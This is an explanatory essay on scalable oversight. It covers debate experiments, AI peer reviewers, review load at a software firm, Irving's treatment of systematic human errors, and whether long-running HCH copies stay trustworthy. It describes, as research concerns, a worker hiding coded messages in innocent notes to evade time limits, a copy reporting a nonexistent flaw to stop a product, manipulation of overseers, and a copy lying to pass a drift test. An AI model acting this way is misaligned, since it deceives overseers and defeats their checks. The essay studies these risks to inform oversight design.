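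A developer's model would normally choose which answer to defend. If the model is right 75 percent of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will also be right 75 percent of the time, so debate is useful only if judges do better than that. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any scalable oversight method had done better than judges who only read an answer that a leading model had chosen to defend.

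In one of the 2024 experiments, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the judges had no time limit, but only the debaters could see the whole story. Debate therefore made up for the judges' lack of access to the text, not a lack of time to read it. The two problems may have similar solutions, because a quotation from the right page helps with both. But a judge without the full text can't check whether a quotation is misleading and has to rely on the other debater to say so.

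Training debaters to win may make them more helpful to judges. Quanta Magazine described a study in which debaters trained to win helped non-expert judges recognise the truth more often than debaters in earlier work, which had no such training.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested debates about code and logic, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later replies barely changed the verdicts, although they might still matter during training. A person with little time might therefore get most of the help by reading one answer and one criticism. The post warns that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge should check the criticism rather than take it on trust. The participants in the law and surgery experiment had trouble with this kind of checking.

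AI systems can already find problems that human experts overlook. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct. At that rate, about four in every 20 such points will be wrong, and someone has to find them.

Adding more AI reviewers helped less than adding different kinds of reviewer. Pairs of AI reviewers agreed on both the target and the criticism 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for pairs of humans. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83 percent of the parts of a paper that a human panel had commented on, but made only 46 percent of the panel's specific criticisms. The study recommends using AI reviewers alongside a human panel.

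A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects expert descriptions of errors in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Some of the examples are arguments that correctly call a program faulty but misidentify the fault. Most oversight experiments record only whether the judge accepts or rejects an answer, so they would count such an argument as a success. If a rater rejected the change to the bank's payment software because of a harmless line, the developer might rewrite that line and resubmit the change with the real flaw still in it.

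### How much work one reviewer now faces

The judges in these experiments checked a single answer or a short program. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the strongest models of 2026 complete tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours or more about half the time. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on the result of a 12-hour task has one minute for every 72 minutes a skilled person would need to do it.

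A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 15 minutes for an average QuALITY story. By the same kind of comparison, the timed readers had one minute for every 23 minutes of reading, and Wen's judges had one for every five. Checking usually takes less time than doing the work, so the 72 is not directly comparable with these figures. But a reviewer who could check a task six times as fast as a skilled person could do it would still need two hours per task.

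The reviewer also can't assume the work is sound, because the models fail at about half of tasks this long. Suppose the reviewer approves every good result and 48 percent of the bad ones, the rate at which Wen's judges approved wrong programs after training. If half of the results are bad, about a third of the approved ones will be bad. The two rates come from different tasks and models, so this is only an illustration.

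*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mid-sized software firm handled a growing amount of work. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026, the firm had roughly met the target, and it attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

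The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026, and the approximate shares imply this change:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
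|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before because there were more reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. The number of pull requests no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewers took over much of the work, reviewing about 84 percent of pull requests, up from about 19 percent.

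Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to look at as before, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Changes attributed to AI took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. That time includes waiting as well as reading, and He and colleagues had no record of how many minutes a reviewer spent on each change.

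They found no sudden drop in quality. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have been good enough, or much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary. But the data would not reveal a defect that nobody had noticed yet. If money went missing only when two particular functions ran together, months might pass before anyone reversed the change that caused it. The firm also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may get different results.

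### Errors that more time leaves in place

People avoid some mistakes when they have more time. The timed readers in QuALITY failed mostly because they hadn't read the relevant paragraphs, and readers who had an hour rarely made the same mistakes. The extra time helped because the answer was in the text and an ordinary reader could recognise it.

The people who researched law and surgery had more time, but many kept their mistakes and became more confident in them. They lacked the knowledge to tell a good source from an irrelevant one, and their initial beliefs shaped what they looked for. A year of legal training might correct the first problem but not necessarily the second, because someone who spends a year collecting support for a wrong answer may become very hard to persuade.

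In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They think alignment research contains many such tasks, and they expect training to concentrate an AI system's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, of which 90 are obvious and ten are subtle. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious mistakes and 10 percent of the subtle ones, or 82 in total. Training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious mistakes but none of the subtle ones, because reviewers seldom penalise them. The model now makes 19 mistakes and the reviewers catch about nine, so their success rate has fallen from 82 to 48 percent without any change in their ability. Wen and colleagues saw something similar in the programs, which after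 training contained fewer of the common errors that judges look for first. A developer who tested reviewers on mistakes from before training would therefore overestimate the share they catch afterwards.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks how debate could tolerate such errors. He treats the human judge as a function H that takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness. Asking again and taking the majority answer corrects H's random errors but not its systematic ones. Irving assumes that systematic errors are not too common, although nobody knows where they are:

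For a question x drawn from a distribution μ, the probability that H(x) is wrong is at most ε.

Irving changes the rules of a debate in which Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may name a set of questions on which he says people are unreliable, and replace the human answer to any of them with whatever he likes. The set can contain at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ, the distribution that describes how often each kind of question comes up. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds whichever errors Bob chooses.

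Suppose Alice claims that a drug is safe because a person judged one trial to be well designed. Bob can win by including that question in his set and reversing the judgment. If she has 50 trials and needs only 40 of them to be sound, he has to reverse at least 11 judgments. The rule rewards arguments with independent support, much as prover-estimator debate rewards arguments that don't depend heavily on any single claim.

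In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai pointed out that Bob might be able to reverse every answer that matters, because the questions relevant to one debate may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If ε is 1 percent and questions about this drug make up 0.01 percent of μ, Bob can reverse all 50 of Alice's judgments with most of his allowance left. Alice would lose even though her claim is true and well supported.

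The choice of μ causes another difficulty, which Irving discusses. People might be wrong about only 1 percent of the questions they normally encounter, but debaters trained to win may learn to ask unusual questions, most of which could fall within that 1 percent. Measuring errors on the questions that debates produce would avoid this. Developers can collect those questions from the trained debaters, but would still have to find out how often people answer them wrongly.

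Wei Dai asked how anyone could do that when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that developers could raise ε until debate stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. He did not think this was a very good option, since it sets ε by the most that debate can tolerate rather than by what is safe. He added that in some cases developers could get more accurate answers by giving the questions to teams with more expertise and more time.

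It is feasible to have people think for much longer about each question if they judge only a sample. Suppose a developer takes 400 random questions from the ends of debates and gives each one to three experts for a working day. This would take 9,600 hours, while a million ten-minute judgments would take 167,000. If the experts correctly overturned 20 of the original verdicts, short judgments would be wrong at least 5 percent of the time on such questions. The true rate could be higher, because the experts would not overturn a verdict if they made the same mistake as the person who had ten minutes.

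## Whether copies that run for a long time can still be trusted

Spending a working day on a question instead of ten minutes doesn't change an expert much, but thinking for years might change a copy significantly. The copy would know far more than the person it came from, but it might also want different things or reason in ways that nobody could have predicted from its first few hours.

### One run of 1,000 days or many runs of ten minutes

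In October 2019, a participant in an online discussion about AI safety described a model, built without special safety measures, that answers any question as an average person might after thinking about it for ten minutes. The operator can raise the thinking time without limit, and the computation required rises in proportion. The participant asked whether running the model once with 1,000 days of thinking time would be more dangerous than running it many times with ten minutes. If not, there is little safety reason to divide questions among short-lived copies.

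A run of 1,000 days contains 144,000 ten-minute periods. Suppose the person meets one new argument in each period, and one argument in a million would make them abandon the task for some other goal. The chance of meeting such an argument is about 13 percent, whether we use one long run or 144,000 short ones. If the short runs don't communicate, the argument spoils only one answer, but in the long run it affects everything the copy does afterwards, which on average is half of the 1,000 days.

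Another participant replied that developers normally limit thinking time to save money, and that the limit only has to be long enough for the worker to do something useful after reading the notes. On this view, the protection comes from requiring that training produce a model that only tries to answer the question and doesn't, for example, hide coded messages in its answers. Otherwise, workers can easily evade a time limit. A worker who can choose between two equally good words in 27 places can hide any one of 134 million messages in an innocent-looking note, and the next worker can carry on where the first one stopped.

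The same participant saw one safety benefit in short runs. If workers have to write down their progress regularly, developers can read the notes and have a better chance of noticing that a worker has started a project of its own. A single long run could produce no notes before its final answer.

### States of mind that the model has never seen

The participant who proposed the thought experiment imagined that the model might simulate something like a brain, one small step at a time. If simulating ten minutes takes 100,000 steps, simulating 1,000 days takes about 14 billion. But every step follows the same rules, so a model that had learned them could keep applying them.

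The other participant doubted that ten-minute examples would teach the model those rules. Multiplication works the same way for large numbers as for small ones, so a suitable model trained on small numbers can multiply large ones. Many other patterns are harder to extend. For example, a model might learn the cubes of numbers from 0 to 10 by averaging the examples closest to each input. It will do well at 5.5, but at 20 its answer can't exceed 1,000, while the correct answer is 8,000.

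Someone on day 700 of a project may have a private vocabulary for it, an obsession with one approach, or a deep boredom that nobody reaches in ten minutes. If the training examples contain no such states, developers have little idea how the model will behave in them. Even if the model imitated every ten-minute answer perfectly, its later behaviour might not resemble the person's at all.

The proposer expected ten-minute answers to be only a tiny part of the training data. Most of it would be ordinary text, some of which took people a very long time to write. Such text would probably help, but a paper that took a year mainly records its author's conclusions and leaves out most of what the author thought along the way. A model could learn from such papers to write like somebody who has thought for a year, but not learn how a person changes during that year.

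The two participants agreed that the dispute depends on whether people do anything in 1,000 days of thought that they don't also do in a much shorter time. The proposer asked for the smallest x such that learning to give x-minute answers is no easier than learning to give 1,000-day answers. If Harth is right that people who think for a long time also divide their problems, x could be fairly small, and a long run would behave much like a network of short ones. If x is several months, developers could learn little about a long run from short examples. Measuring x would require many examples of people thinking for months, but the reason for using short examples is that such long ones are expensive.

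### A copy that shares our values may still disobey

The requirement to answer only the question conflicts with the aim of imitating a person. A critic of HCH imagined somebody who knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. If we ask this person for the capital of France, they will reply "42". A faithful copy will do the same because it shares our values, and so it will fail at its task.

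The critic also pointed out that people with the same values act differently when they have different resources. Someone who wouldn't try to influence an election now might try if they had a trillion dollars. A copy that has thought for 1,000 days has a similar advantage over the person who asked the question. If it was asked whether a change to the bank's payment software is safe, it might have concluded that the whole product will ruin the bank's customers, and report a flaw that doesn't exist in order to stop it, even if its values haven't changed since the first day.

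A defender of HCH answered that he only wanted an obedient research assistant to help people design a better system later. The critic replied that we were supposed to trust the assistant because it imitates a trustworthy person, so the defender needs another reason to expect it to be more obedient than that person. Checking that every answer sticks to the task would not remove the person's motive to say something else either, because someone who badly wants to say "42" will look for a permitted way to say it.

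Short runs reduce this problem but don't solve it. A worker who has ten minutes and sees one function of the bank's code will rarely learn anything that seems to justify disobeying.

### Overseers who see very little

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer in Christiano's plans. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can look at as much material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, limited set. This limit applies to the original question and to every answer a copy returns, but not to material the overseer passes on using pointers.

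The limit is meant to keep out inputs that would turn an overseer against the system, such as a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat or an odd pattern that exploits a weakness in human perception. In a large tree, a copy that received such an input could try to corrupt the others.

Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. If the overseer knows 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word inputs and 10²⁸ possible seven-word inputs. Saunders estimates that the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds to 10 to 38 words of typical English, where each word limits what is likely to follow. By this measure a time limit provides almost no protection, because a person can read 2,500 words in ten minutes, and there are roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰ typical English texts of that length.

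If an overseer could receive only 10⁸ different inputs, developers could write down the overseer's response to each one and replace the person with a table. A team of 1,000 people spending ten minutes per entry could finish the table in about eight years, and others could search it for dangerous responses. That search would be impossible with 10³⁰ entries. But a low-bandwidth overseer can do no more than the table that could replace it, so, as Saunders notes, anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could perform a task should also doubt that many copies of the overseer could.

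An engineer has to judge this paragraph from a test report: "The pump passed every test we ran. We did not run it at full pressure." The engineer sees at once that the pump may be unsafe. Suppose the paragraph is instead divided among copies of the engineer who each see only two words. One sees "passed every" and calls it favourable, and another sees "did not" and can't tell what the testers didn't do. If a program decides by counting these verdicts, the pump may well pass.

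The copies could do better with an explicit method. Some would find the verb in each sentence, others would work out what "not" applies to, and others would connect "it" with the pump. They would then know that nobody had tested the pump at full pressure. Somebody would still have to ask whether that matters, and that question isn't in the paragraph. The engineer asks it out of habit, from experience with pumps, but in the tree somebody has to make asking such questions part of the method beforehand.

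Because the text is divided so finely, no copy would read the whole of a threat to the engineer if the report also contained one. But a tree that can reassemble the meaning of the test results can also reassemble the meaning of the threat. Its designers have to make sure that the copies handle this meaning in pieces, without any copy reading it in a form that would influence them. A critic of a related scheme, which limited messages to 280 characters, warned that a first message only has to make the reader curious enough to ask for the next one, not persuade them.

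Dividing a question can also change what the system is trying to do. Saunders divides the question "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" This seemingly harmless division would make the system pursue its own estimate of the user's values, and if the estimate is wrong, the system may have no reason to stop when the user objects. A system that accepts such correction is called corrigible, and the designers of a low-bandwidth tree would need a much clearer definition of corrigibility before they could check whether each way of dividing a task preserves it.

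A low-bandwidth overseer also can't use the practised skills that Wei Dai described. Christiano accepts that such an overseer would translate sentences less well than a person who reads them whole, but suggests that it could learn to use ordinary translators' work safely. He is more optimistic about recognising images, after playing three rounds of a game in which two debaters describe a picture to a judge. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the left ear, and so on until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believes that the honest debater can win quite easily, and that a tree could follow the same steps in reverse to classify the picture. However, the tree would have to find a description, which the debaters already have in mind when they start.

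These complications made Saunders more nervous about amplification once he understood that Christiano favoured the low-bandwidth version. A researcher in a later discussion thought the low-bandwidth version was unlikely to be competitive with other AI systems, and preferred to let overseers read normally while filtering out strange inputs. Saunders still considers the high-bandwidth version worth studying, perhaps as a fallback for limited tasks over a limited time. If the high-bandwidth version can't divide a task successfully, the low-bandwidth version can't either.

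### How a copy might change over the years

Limiting what a copy reads doesn't prevent it from changing through its own thinking. Suppose a copy's willingness to break a rule shifts every ten minutes by one-millionth of the range from never to always. If the shifts go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and after 1,000 days the total is typically about 0.04 percent of the range. If they all go in the same direction, the total is 14.4 percent. Over a long run, the total change therefore depends mostly on whether something keeps pushing the copy the same way, even if the push is too small to detect in a day.

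One writer on HCH compares such pushes to attractors, states that a system returns to after a disturbance. A flashing pattern that brainwashes the viewer would be a poor attractor, because a small error in copying it would destroy the effect. Ordinary human tendencies make better attractors. For instance, a copy that has worked alone for years might decide that only it understands the problem. It might then take colleagues' disagreement as further proof that they don't understand, so the disagreement would strengthen the belief it should have corrected.

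Isolation makes this more likely, and a fast copy would be isolated even if it could write to anyone. At 100 times human speed, it would experience an eight-hour wait for a colleague's reply as 33 days. Other fast copies could keep it company, but copies of the same person might all be moving towards the same attractor.

Christiano has remarked that a person who lives for 10,000 years would not automatically be aligned. This matters because critics of HCH sometimes treat such a person as a safe standard that HCH fails to meet. Nobody has experience of a person thinking for longer than a human lifetime.

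Researchers disagree about what the long history of whole societies suggests about whether such copies would stay trustworthy. One researcher used to think that humanity could safely spend centuries or even millennia working out its values before building a superintelligent AI. He lost much of this confidence after concluding that moral change often comes from unstable social pressures, such as competition to display whatever virtue is in fashion, and only partly from philosophical progress. His father, who had lived through China's Cultural Revolution, had warned him to watch for another one.

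Another participant replied that the long-term trends are fairly predictable, since societies tend to turn against slavery, torture and war as they get richer, and that the upheavals in between are temporary. The first researcher still worried that a society might build an AI during an upheaval and give it the values of that moment permanently. A copy whose judgment is poor for only two months out of 33 poses a similar problem if it has to make an irreversible decision during those two months. The comparison with societies is weaker for a copy working alone, which has nobody to impress, so social pressure should affect an organisation of copies more than a single long thinker.

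### More thinking by an unreliable thinker

Even if a copy's values never changed, its conclusions might not improve. In 2023, Wei Dai asked Christiano why HCH would be worth approximating when human reasoning seems so unreliable, even among experts. One of his examples was Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor puts $1,000 in an open box, and puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave the $1,000 behind. People who take both boxes argue that the contents are already fixed, but they usually get only $1,000. Most professional decision theorists apparently favour taking both, which Dai considers a mistake.

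Many philosophers would disagree with him about the answer, but specialists have argued about the problem for decades without settling it. Whichever answer is right, many intelligent people have thought about it for years and are still wrong. Dai also mentioned that nearly everyone is overconfident, including about morality and other subjects that matter for AI alignment.

Whether more time helps depends on how easily people leave their mistakes compared with how easily they fall into them. Let a be the chance that somebody who is wrong corrects the mistake in a given year, and b the chance that somebody who is right gives up the right answer. If these chances stay the same, the probability of being right after a very long time approaches:

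a / (a + b)

Suppose that each year a person has a 10 percent chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 2 percent chance of abandoning a right one. Someone who starts with an even chance of being right then has a 74 percent chance after ten years, and eventually about 83 percent. If the two rates are swapped, the chance falls to 26 percent after ten years and eventually to about 17 percent. The starting chance doesn't affect these long-run figures. People may also correct themselves less often as they become attached to an answer, in which case someone who thinks for a long time can settle on a mistake permanently.

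Christiano's account of considered judgment is a partial reply because it encourages people to keep questioning their own plans. This should help with mistakes the person can recognise. It does less for the systematic errors that survived extra research in the experiments with human judges, because someone who finds a bad argument convincing will probably still be convinced on review. Bringing in people who reason differently would help more. One participant in the discussions of HCH noted that the "human" in a real system would probably be a research group with software and outside advisers.

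### Choosing how long each run should last

Longer runs waste less time on catching up, but the benefit soon levels off. If a worker needs two hours to read the notes, going beyond a week gains little:

| Length of each run | Share of time left for new work | Runs needed for 1,000 hours of new work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 500 |
| 8 hours | 75% | 167 |
| 40 hours | 95% | 27 |
| 400 hours | 99.5% | 3 |

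At each handover, a developer can also inspect the notes and start again with an unchanged copy. If these figures were typical, the developer would have little reason to choose 400 hours over 40. But the figures are optimistic for research, where the notes get longer as the project grows.

A developer could avoid much of this problem by having one copy study a subject for six months, testing it, and saving its state. Every later run would start from that saved state and end after a day. Each later copy would then have an expert's knowledge, but no copy would have more than six months and a day in which to drift. The developer would have only one long-running copy to examine, though an undetected fault in it would be present in every later copy.

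Restarting also lets a manipulator try one message after another on what is effectively the same mind, which never remembers the earlier attempts. Once a message works, it will work on nearly every run. A worker that ran for longer might become suspicious after the third attempt. Shorter runs therefore help against manipulation that builds up slowly, but they can make it easier to find a single message that works at once, unless the developer also limits what workers may read or has other copies check their messages. Checking every worker with a second one would roughly double the computation.

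A developer who does need long runs could watch for drift. Once a week, the developer could duplicate the working copy, ask the duplicate a fixed set of questions about what it would and wouldn't do, and then shut the duplicate down. The working copy would never see the questions, so it could not memorise its earlier answers. The developer would stop the run if the duplicate's answers differed from the original person's by more than the answers of two fresh copies differ from each other. The test would miss a copy that had changed its goals and was willing to lie about them, since the copy would still know what the original person would have said.
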